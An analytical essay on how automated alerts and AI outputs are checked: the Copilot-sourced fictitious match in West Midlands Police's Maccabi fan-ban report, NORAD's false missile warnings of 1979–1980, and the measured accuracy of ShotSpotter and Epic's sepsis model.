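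The force had already taken a position before it wrote each justification, which made it more likely to select evidence that supported it. On October 9 the group's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans, and the gold commander's reply the next day contained several of the false claims. After the ban drew public criticism, the chair asked for a full written account, which contained still more false claims. An AI assistant makes it faster to gather supporting evidence, and an officer has little reason to doubt an answer that supports the force's position.

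### The force's defence

Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, who became gold commander the day after the group advised the ban, denied that anyone had looked for the West Ham match to justify the ban. He told the Home Affairs Committee that the search took place when the force still expected to host the supporters (*Oral evidence*, 2026), and the dates in Guildford's later letter support this. He also said that national police guidance recommends online research, so an officer who looked up past fixtures was following good practice.

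The force also had real grounds for concern. There had been serious disorder in Amsterdam, and Cooke accepted that some Maccabi fans had targeted Muslims and pro-Palestinians there. In 2023 West Midlands Police had made 50 arrests when fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw visited Villa Park. A terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue on October 2 raised tensions further. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation, and he attributed the imbalance in the force's communications to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion.

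The force's other, weaker argument was that a peer review by the UK Football Policing Unit had supported its decisions, as Guildford told MPs. According to Hello Rayo's *Decision to ban Israel fans from Aston Villa fixture 'not politically-influenced'*, the review found no preferable option. It described the "least-worst" choice as either reducing the number of away fans or keeping the ban, subject to discussions with the government. This is lukewarm support for a ban, and the reviewers wrote it in October, before the inspectorate had examined the evidence from Amsterdam.

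### What Parliament heard about AI

Guildford gave three explanations of the West Ham error in six weeks. On December 1 he said it was the result of "social media scraping". When Kohler suggested that the force had done an AI search, he answered "No, not at all". On January 6 he told the committee, "We do not use AI", and said that an officer had found the match on Google after a search of the national football intelligence system produced nothing. When the chair asked whether this was Google's own AI function, Guildford replied that, as far as he had been told, it was just a Google search. O'Hara added that "AI was not used".

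Guildford finally named Copilot in his letter of January 12. In the passage quoted by The Spectator Australia, he wrote that he "had understood and been advised" that the match came from Google, and that his belief was "honestly held". A football officer had searched Google and the intelligence manager had searched with Copilot, so the earlier explanation was incomplete but had some basis.

The committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by January 6, and one of them told the inspectorate "in clear terms" that Copilot was the source. The committee criticised Guildford for "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier and he gave another wrong answer when he returned.

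Guildford's lack of curiosity was only part of the problem, because the force's senior leaders also had no reliable record of which statements in the finished report came from AI. When he answered the committee, he depended on what his staff remembered and chose to tell him. The evidence given to the committee suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, so anyone who had used it had a reason to keep quiet. If the report had listed the source of each claim, he could have found out before the first hearing which ones came from AI.

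Within a week of learning about Copilot, Guildford could tell MPs the date of the search, who ran it and where the result went next. Somebody could have found this out in November. Until they did, the accurate answer to the question about AI was "I don't know". A categorical denial on behalf of a whole police force needed much stronger evidence than one officer's account of one search.

### Consequences and new guidance

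On January 14, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told the Commons that she had lost confidence in Guildford (Hossein-Pour and Lynch, 2026, *Home Secretary no longer trusts West Midlands Police Chief*). He retired that month. His payment on leaving was almost £60,000, according to *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026).

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) opened an investigation in January and announced on August 26 that it was examining the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. By then it had looked at more than 600 pieces of evidence. According to LBC's *Former West Midlands Police chief facing gross misconduct probe*, Guildford is accused of failing to ensure due diligence over the report. He, one officer and the staff member are under investigation for potential gross misconduct, and the other two officers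 for the less serious allegation of misconduct. The IOPC will not decide whether anyone has a case to answer until the investigation ends.

None of the five recommendations in the committee's February report mentions AI. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommends that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, update its intelligence guidance to cover AI. The report also recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around intelligence products and risk assessments made with AI. The UK Resilience Academy is to publish new guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026, under which members should declare where they have used AI and treat its output as always needing human verification.

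West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work. The ban is simple, but the Copilot search was apparently already unauthorised, so the force also needs a way to detect breaches. The ban would not prevent errors such as the figure of 5,000 officers, which seems to have been a human estimate presented as fact.

A duty to declare AI use could also fail, because the person who writes a report may not know that AI was used. The silver commander wrote this report, but the intelligence manager had run the search seven weeks earlier, and Guildford didn't say in his letter whether the email with the result mentioned Copilot. If it didn't, the silver commander could have declared in good faith that the report contained no AI material. For the declaration to work, the person who runs a search has to record the tool next to the result, and everyone who copies the result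 has to copy that record too.

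## False missile warnings at NORAD, 1979–1980

In 1979 and 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, falsely warned US officers of hundreds of Soviet missiles. In November 1979, test data appeared on screens as a live attack. In June 1980, a faulty component filled warning messages with missiles that did not exist. The officers checked the warnings against an independent source and established within minutes that no attack was under way. By contrast, nobody at West Midlands Police compared the invented football match with a fixture list before it went into the force's report.

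### The warning chain

Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) described the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile itself minutes later. A missile from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

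NORAD's computers analysed the sensor data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's alternate centre at Fort Ritchie. The satellites and the newest radar, Pave Paws, also sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's results with data that had never passed through NORAD's computers.

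NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles.

If anything looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts held a phone conference. These conferences had three levels, each involving more senior people than the last.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
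|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 | 0 |

### Test data on live screens, November 9, 1979

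On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The same false attack appeared simultaneously at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, but only because all three command posts were displaying the output of one computer system.

The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the US and Canada, and missile bases went on low-level alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, which cites the New York Times. The President's airborne command post, a plane from which he could direct a nuclear war, took off without him. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces were on "full alert", which would have been considerably more serious than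 a low-level alert.

The warning centre contacted US radar sites and learned that they were not detecting any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The satellites did not confirm an attack either. Gulf News reports that it took six minutes to establish that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight, and adds that the system transmitted the test data for three minutes. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

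NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not replicate the precise failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Many accounts still repeat newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

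NORAD was running such tests on its live warning computers because it had no others. It had asked for a separate test system, but the request was turned down for lack of funds.

### False counts in June 1980

The faulty component first caused an error on May 28, 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Officers recognised this as an anomaly and took no action.

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. SAC staff phoned NORAD, where staff saw no missiles. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, within two minutes of the first reading. According to the timeline Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Jimmy Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles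 six minutes after the first reading, this time supposedly from radar data. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference automatically triggered other precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off and did so after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, then stayed in the air for several hours. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false reading.

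June 3 is also the likelier date for a famous phone call to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to November 9, 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3. The hour fits June, and Odom did monitor that night's conference, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November.

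NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of June 6 the fault returned. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and SAC crews started their engines again. NORAD had added software after June 3 to recognise the error if it recurred, but the software did not do so in time. Officers called a missile display conference within two minutes, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

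Investigators traced the false counts to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a device that formatted NORAD's results as messages. The circuit randomly replaced zeros in the filler message with 2s, so "000" could become "200". The analysis was correct and the error entered during formatting, as in the hypothetical fuel-depot report, where the software filled an empty casualty field with a zero. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its officers could not see the false numbers they were sending.

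This explanation was not quite certain. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark next to that sentence.

### What the conference counts show

The published counts are unusually informative for a secret system. They separate routine events from possible threats and show how far officers escalated each alarm. Officers evaluated a possible threat about every five days in 1979 and about every two and a half days in the first half of 1980. If all four threat assessments began as display conferences about possible threats, duty officers resolved 143 of the 147 alarms without escalating them further.

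None of the 147 alerts was an attack, so the system's precision as an attack detector was zero. This is a poor measure of its quality because the base rate of attacks was also zero, so even a perfect sensor could not have produced a true alert. Recall is undefined because there were no attacks to detect. If the whole warning system had been switched off for those 18 months, the record would have shown no false alarms and no misses.

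Soviet missile tests offered a partial way to check for missed launches. Brown put the number of tests at 50 to 60 a year, and the satellites should have detected every one. Comparing their detections with an independent list of tests would show what share of test launches they detected (their recall). It would not show how the system would perform against hundreds of missiles at once, perhaps after the first explosions had destroyed some of the radars.

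A false-positive rate also cannot be calculated, because nobody published how many heat sources and flying objects the sensors examined. The count of false alarms is incomplete too. Officials had precise totals for sensor alarms, but the June 1980 alerts came from a different kind of fault, in which a computer or communications device sent out false information. Hart and Goldwater found that nobody kept records of such cases before June 1980. NORAD spokesmen roughly estimated that they happened two or three times a year.

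Sources list either four or five threat assessment conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, lists five because it includes June 6. Four is probably correct, since a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that officers kept the alert below the level of a threat assessment conference.

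Eighteen months is also too short to establish a typical rate. On June 21, 1978, a computer error at a radar site led to a seven-minute conference. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that it was the third threat assessment call that year. Three calls in under six months is more than twice the rate for 1979 and early 1980.

### Why comparison with the sensors worked

In June, officers had three reasons to think the data were wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the displays at different command posts did not match. The sensor data were the strongest evidence because they reached the command posts without passing through the faulty device. A broken circuit at NORAD could put 200 missiles on SAC's screen, but it could not affect the satellites' detection of hot missile exhaust.

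How much a silent sensor should reassure anyone depends on that sensor's recall and false-alarm probability:

odds of attack after silence = odds before × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false-alarm probability)

If satellites would detect 95% of large attacks and rarely give false alarms, the absence of a detection cuts the odds of a real attack to about a twentieth of their previous value. If they would detect only half of large attacks, the odds fall by only half. The safeguard therefore depended on how reliably the satellites would detect a real attack, which nobody could measure.

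A second person reading the same display is a much weaker check. If the screen shows 200 missiles, both people will see 200 whether or not any exist, so their agreement barely changes the odds that the attack is real. A second reader can still catch a misreading or notice that the numbers make no sense, as officers did in June when the counts changed at random. This would be less reliable against a realistic simulation like the one NORAD was testing in November, because such software is designed to look like an attack.

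Comparing sensors also takes time, as an alert on October 3, 1979, showed. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described being called at 4 a.m. because one of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a missile that would land off Oregon. The Pentagon's duty officer considered a higher-level call with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

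The radar had picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a high-confidence track of a real object falling out of orbit. A high-confidence track means that the object is probably real, but it does not show that the object is a missile.

Sensors can also detect a launch without establishing its target. In March 1980 they detected Soviet missiles coming from the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then the President's airborne command post was already taxiing.

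The officers who planned to intercept the Chinese ship in 2026 went back to the underlying intelligence only shortly before the boarding. SAC's officers had the sensor data on the same boards as NORAD's false counts. But they had been told to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack, so the crews were running to their aircraft before anyone had finished comparing the sensor data with the counts.

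### The repairs

To prevent another false alert like the one on November 9, the Air Force built a $16 million test facility in Colorado Springs, away from the live system. GAO expected the facility to stop test data from causing false alerts, because nobody would need to run tests on the warning computers any more.

After June 1980, NORAD also changed how it sent messages:

- New software traced each message through its preparation and checked that what went out matched what had gone in.
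- A new display showed NORAD's officers what the other command posts were receiving.
- The filler message became an ordinary line test with no fields for missiles.
- An alarm at NORAD went off if the system sent a real warning message.

SAC also changed its instructions to require its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This was probably the most useful change because it protected against unforeseen faults in NORAD's computers, while the new line test removed only one way a broken circuit could generate false missile data.

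None of this addressed errors in interpreting real objects or events that sensors detected. GAO warned that such false indications could recur because no system can cover every exception. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alert measures.

### Whether the system worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people caught the machines' errors. They had good evidence for this, since nobody took an irreversible step and launching a nuclear attack would have required many more decisions by senior civilian and military leaders. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the defense secretary pointed out that the precautions were milder than those of the 1950s and 1960s, when SAC kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. Keeping the bombers on the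 ground was safer, but it meant crews had to get ready at every warning, however doubtful.

GAO took a more serious view, writing in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis" and telling Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, is among those who argue that safeguards can themselves cause new failures, and several details of these cases support him. The filler message that carried the false counts was meant to make communications more reliable. The conference meant to end the June 3 alert contributed to the launch of a plane. NORAD caused the June 6 alert while looking for the source of the previous one.

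According to the National Security Archive, Sagan also argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the deeper problem was how they had designed and run the system. He is right about the chip, since circuits fail routinely and this one caused an alert only because the filler message looked like an attack warning and nothing compared outgoing messages with the original data.

The record of caught errors is also too short to prove that the safeguards were good enough. If each of the 147 possible threats had carried a 2% chance of a disastrous mistake, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through them all safely. At the rate of such threats in early 1980, a 2% risk would mean almost three disasters a year. The true risk was surely far lower, because many further steps stood between an alert and a launch, but 147 safe outcomes are too few to establish how much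 lower. These alerts also occurred outside a military crisis. Sagan argues that they could have gone worse if relations had been tenser or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them.

The precautions could also alarm the Soviet Union. After the November alert, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, was more sympathetic. He wrote in an internal memo that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him (State Department, 1979). In June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with their own. A US defense official said only that he hoped the Soviet system had safeguards as good as America's.

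Brown was much more worried in private than in the answers he proposed for the press. On June 7 he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system, and that the department should be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with minimal publicity. Six days later he recommended telling reporters that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, which nobody could have known to be true.

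Safeguards against false alarms can also make a real warning easier to dismiss. Brown did not want repeated false alarms to lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after officers had decided that the June 3 data were wrong. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with a few minutes of false data.

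## Gunshot and sepsis alerts: claimed and measured accuracy

ShotSpotter alerts police in American cities to gunfire, and the Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Shootings and sepsis are common enough for outsiders to compare the alerts with what happened, whereas nobody could measure how well NORAD's system detected attacks because none occurred. For both products, outsiders reported much lower figures than the developers did. ShotSpotter's maker claims 97% accuracy, while city auditors in Chicago and New York found that police confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts. These figures can all be correct because they measure different things.

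### From a loud noise to a police alert

ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, installs microphones around a neighbourhood. When several of them pick up the same bang, software calculates where it came from. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the software uses both the angle at which the sound reaches each sensor and the differences in arrival time. The second method rests on a simple relation:

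distance to A − distance to B = speed of sound × (arrival time at A − arrival time at B)

Sound travels about 343 metres per second. If it reaches sensor A half a second before sensor B, the source is about 170 metres closer to A. The points that fit this difference form a curve on the map. A third sensor adds another curve, and the source should lie where the two cross. New York's contract requires a location within 25 metres, a distance sound travels in about 0.07 seconds, so even a slightly delayed echo can push the estimate outside that limit.

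An algorithm flags sounds that resemble gunshots. A company reviewer listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and decides, ideally within a minute of the sound, whether to alert the police. According to a company document that AP reported on, reviewers should consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire, whether the pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they are 100% certain.

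Reviewers dismiss most of the sounds, so they probably prevent many false alarms. But they listen to the same recording that the algorithm analyzed, and the company acknowledges that fireworks can sound like gunfire. Even a reviewer who is certain may be wrong, and usually only someone at the scene can find out.

### The company's 97%

SoundThinking paid the consultancy Edgeworth Economics to check its accuracy claim. The resulting *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, when the company sent 270,367 alerts. In 0.36% of cases, customers said that no gunfire had occurred. If that is a share of alerts, it comes to about 970 false alarms that year across all customers.

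This count includes an error only if a police department reports it and the company agrees after reviewing the incident. If officers respond to an alert, find nothing, and don't tell the company, the alert counts as correct. Edgeworth checked that the company's records were consistent and recalculated the rates from them, but it did not check whether anyone had fired a gun.

The company's count probably understates false alarms more than misses. Officers who find an empty street have little reason to report it, because it doesn't prove that nobody fired. A miss is easier to report because there may be a victim or shell casings, and under New York's contract the city gets a credit if there are enough misses.

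It also understates misses, because a shooting that ShotSpotter misses goes uncounted unless someone calls the police. Edgeworth opens its own report with a Brookings Institution estimate that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported. That estimate is doubtful because it was based on ShotSpotter data, in which any firework mistaken for a gun would look like an unreported shooting.

ShotSpotter may reduce the number of 911 calls about gunfire, which could reveal shots it missed. The Chicago inspector general cites a 2020 study in St. Louis that found these calls fell by about 30% after the sensors went in. Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) describes a study with a similar finding in Detroit.

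In its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), Edgeworth Analytics tested whether customers that rarely report errors were inflating the average accuracy. It removed the customers that reported least, and the accuracy never fell below 96.65%. This shows that a few such customers aren't inflating the average, but the test can't detect underreporting by customers in general. If every customer reported only one in twenty false alarms, they would all look equally diligent, and removing some of them wouldn't reveal the problem.

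A direct test would involve setting off guns and fireworks at recorded times and places, without telling the reviewers, and counting the alerts. On its page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, SoundThinking answers the question about false alerts by citing Edgeworth's work, which was not such a test. The law review article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that the company has largely skipped the validation testing and error-rate analysis expected of a forensic method.

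### What police found at the scene

The Chicago inspector general counted how often officers who responded to an alert found evidence of a gun crime. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, similarly counted confirmed shootings. Physical evidence, video, victims, witnesses or 911 calls reporting a shooting could serve as confirmation.

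| Figure | What it divides | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | Alerts with evidence of a gun crime ÷ all alerts | 4,556 ÷ 50,176 | 9.1% |
| Chicago, same period | Alerts with evidence of a gun crime ÷ alerts with a recorded outcome | 4,556 ÷ 41,830 | 10.9% |
| New York, June 2023 | Confirmed shootings ÷ all alerts | 122 ÷ 940 | 13% |
| New York's contract measure, Manhattan, February 2022 | Alerts ÷ (alerts + known misses) | 105 ÷ 135 | 78% |

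In Chicago, officers or dispatchers had recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts. Even if all of them had led to evidence of a gun crime, the share of alerts that did so would rise from 9.1% to only 26%. The inspector general also kept about 8,400 records marked as duplicates, because some of them held useful information. If several alerts concerned one shooting and only one led to a crime report, the others lowered the share. Removing all the duplicates without losing any gun crimes would raise it to about 11%.

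A bigger difficulty is that police may find no evidence of a real shooting. A bullet can miss everything, a revolver doesn't eject its casings, and witnesses may not want to talk. New York therefore separates unfounded alerts, where officers decided something else made the noise, from unconfirmed ones, where they could not tell. In June 2023, 47 alerts were unfounded and 771 were unconfirmed. If officers classified the rest correctly, the system's precision that month was between 13% (if none of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire) and 95% (if all of them were).

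The range narrows if one knows how often real gunfire leaves evidence that officers find:

precision = share of alerts confirmed ÷ share of real gunfire alerts that officers can confirm

If officers can confirm half of the cases of real gunfire, the precision of New York's gunshot alerts in June 2023 was 26%. A precision of 97% would mean that officers could confirm only about 13% of those cases. Nobody has published the true share that officers can confirm. Police could estimate it by returning to the sites of a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, searching longer in daylight and checking nearby cameras.

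The unfounded alerts alone are hard to reconcile with the company's figure. They made up 5% of New York's alerts in June 2023, about fourteen times the 0.36% that Edgeworth reported for all customers in 2022. At the company's rate, New York would have had three or four that month instead of 47. Officers may have wrongly dismissed some real shootings, but many departments probably also never report unfounded alerts to the company.

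### A contract that ignores false alarms

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to score at least 90% on a formula that divides alerts by the sum of alerts and known misses. Misses include shootings that the sensors did not pick up and those that the software or a reviewer dismissed. The formula treats every alert as a real shooting, so false alarms improve the score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 known misses, for a score of 78%. Another 200 false alarms would have raised it to 91%.

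The formula resembles recall but applies different standards to misses and detections. A miss counts only if police know that a shooting occurred, whereas an alert counts as a detection even if officers find nothing. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known misses, for a score of 88%. If police confirmed between 8% and 20% of those alerts, the range the auditors found citywide in the months they sampled from 2022 and 2023, ShotSpotter detected only about 36% to 59% of confirmed shootings. This estimate is rough because Manhattan's confirmation rate may have differed, but it applies the same standard to detections and misses.

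The company blamed Manhattan's misses on noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and moved or replaced some sensors. By the first half of 2023, all five boroughs scored above 90%. The formula can't show how much of the improvement came from catching more shootings and how much from sending more alerts.

### The replies from the company and police

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* reasonably argues that the inspector general examined what police did with the alerts, not the accuracy of the tool, and relied on incomplete data. The inspector general concluded only that police responses rarely produced documented evidence of a gun crime. That matters to a city paying for the responses, even if many of the alerts were real gunfire.

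After the New York audit, SoundThinking (2024) said the most important question was whether the system tells police about gunfire in real time, helps them respond safely and saves lives. The New York police also objected to counting confirmed shootings, partly because evidence can turn up later, but they kept no record of how often it did.

The audit itself contains the best evidence for their side. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, so officers might never have gone to them without an alert. That is about one such shooting for every 28 alerts. Officers also reached ShotSpotter alerts an average of 1 minute 38 seconds faster than outdoor shootings reported by phone, and the true advantage is larger because callers take time to dial. But officers spent about 427 hours that month on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, or twice that if two officers went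 to each.

Critics have overstated their case too. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, said that "false positives" sent police to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. His own auditors had found that 5% of the alerts were unfounded and 82% were unconfirmed. His claim that the contract gave SoundThinking no incentive to reduce false alarms was better supported. The company replied that its contracts contain performance standards and penalties, but the penalty the auditors described applied only to missed gunshots.

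### Contract decisions in 2025 and 2026

Lander refused to register New York's renewal in February 2025 because of procedural flaws, including an extra year that the original contract did not allow. He did not base the decision on the audit, because his power over contracts covers only procedure.

Other cities have made their decisions with quite different evidence. According to TribLive, the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (August 2025) found that police responded about 63% faster with ShotSpotter, but that it had not led to a surge in arrests or a significant fall in gun incidents. In February 2026, the council in Sparks, Nevada, unanimously approved a three-year contract worth $1.19 million after the police chief presented a dashboard of results. A resident objected that the dashboard left out false alarms (Shaw, 2026, *Sparks City Council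 Renews SoundThinking Inc. Contract*).

Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June 2026 to spend almost $2.1 million on extending the city's ShotSpotter contract to March 2027, according to WXYZ's *City council approves extending ShotSpotter contract in Detroit through March 2027*. A mother told the council that an alert had saved her seven-year-old son's life. A resident quoted in CBS News' *Detroit City Council OKs $2M ShotSpotter extension* asked whether the money would save more lives elsewhere, a question that can't be settled with accuracy figures.

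In Detroit, measured accuracy also depends heavily on which outcome is counted. Ramjee and Wong (2026), in *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, reported that 798 of 5,853 alerts (13.6%) led police to recover a gun but only two led to an arrest. It seems unlikely that police found so many guns and arrested almost nobody, so the data may not link most arrests to alerts. The period they give also begins in February 2018, three years before the system was fully active, and their study was still under peer review. The police figures are also unclear, as the chief's reported count of arrests for 2025 was 256 at one meeting and 78 at another.

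Denver police respond to a gunshot alert only if there were at least three shots, someone also called 911, or the alert came from a known hotspot, according to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology* (2026). The rule saves officers' time, but they may never reach a person hit by a single shot outside a hotspot if nobody calls 911. Denver's contract for the technology is ending, and the city has not arranged a replacement.

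Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson switched off ShotSpotter in 2024. In 2026, more than 72% of voters in a non-binding referendum supported a return to gunshot detection. The council then voted 43–7 to press for a new contract within 30 days, as CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand* reports. Johnson first wants to finish a free pilot to measure the accuracy of the available systems. If the pilot relies on customers to report errors, it will have the same weakness as the company's 97% figure.

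### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals can usually find out later whether a patient had sepsis, so they have far fewer unconfirmed alerts than the police. Epic sells the software that many American hospitals use for patient records. Epic's sepsis model uses data in those records, such as vital signs and test results, to calculate a risk score and update it throughout a patient's stay.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the original model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so its precision was 12%.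 It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its recall was 33%.

Epic had reported an accuracy index of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The index, also used in the polygraph example, is here the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Unlike precision, it doesn't depend directly on the base rate, so the rarity of sepsis at Michigan can't explain the gap.

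Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays it flagged. Epic objected that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. Tuning the threshold can reduce missed cases by adding false alarms, or the reverse, but it can't improve the index, which already covers every threshold.

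The developer's claim is harder to interpret because the model's measured accuracy depends on when its scores are taken. One of the original model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which often means that the doctor already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that doctors are already treating the patient. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the index was 0.87 if they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It was 0.62 if they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to guessing if they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, a common test for infection.

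Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, Epic changed the definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. Local training makes sense, since Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the original model's index ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. But it also means that hospitals may be running different models, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the model will work at another.

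Even an imprecise alert can help if the response is quick and easy. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent alerts from Epic's system to doctors and pharmacists for some patients but not others. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. The trial covered about 600 patients in one department, where staff already expect to assess everyone quickly.

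### How false alarms lead staff to ignore true ones

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less often or less carefully after many unhelpful alerts. In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), people worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most participants responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were true. They could not tell which alarms were true, so they ignored many true ones.

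This lowers the recall that matters to a patient:

effective recall = system's recall × chance that staff act on a true alert

The original sepsis model had a recall of 33% at Michigan, meaning it flagged a third of sepsis cases. If staff acted on half of those alerts, they would respond to only about 17% of sepsis cases. A published recall figure is therefore too optimistic if it assumes that staff respond to every alert.

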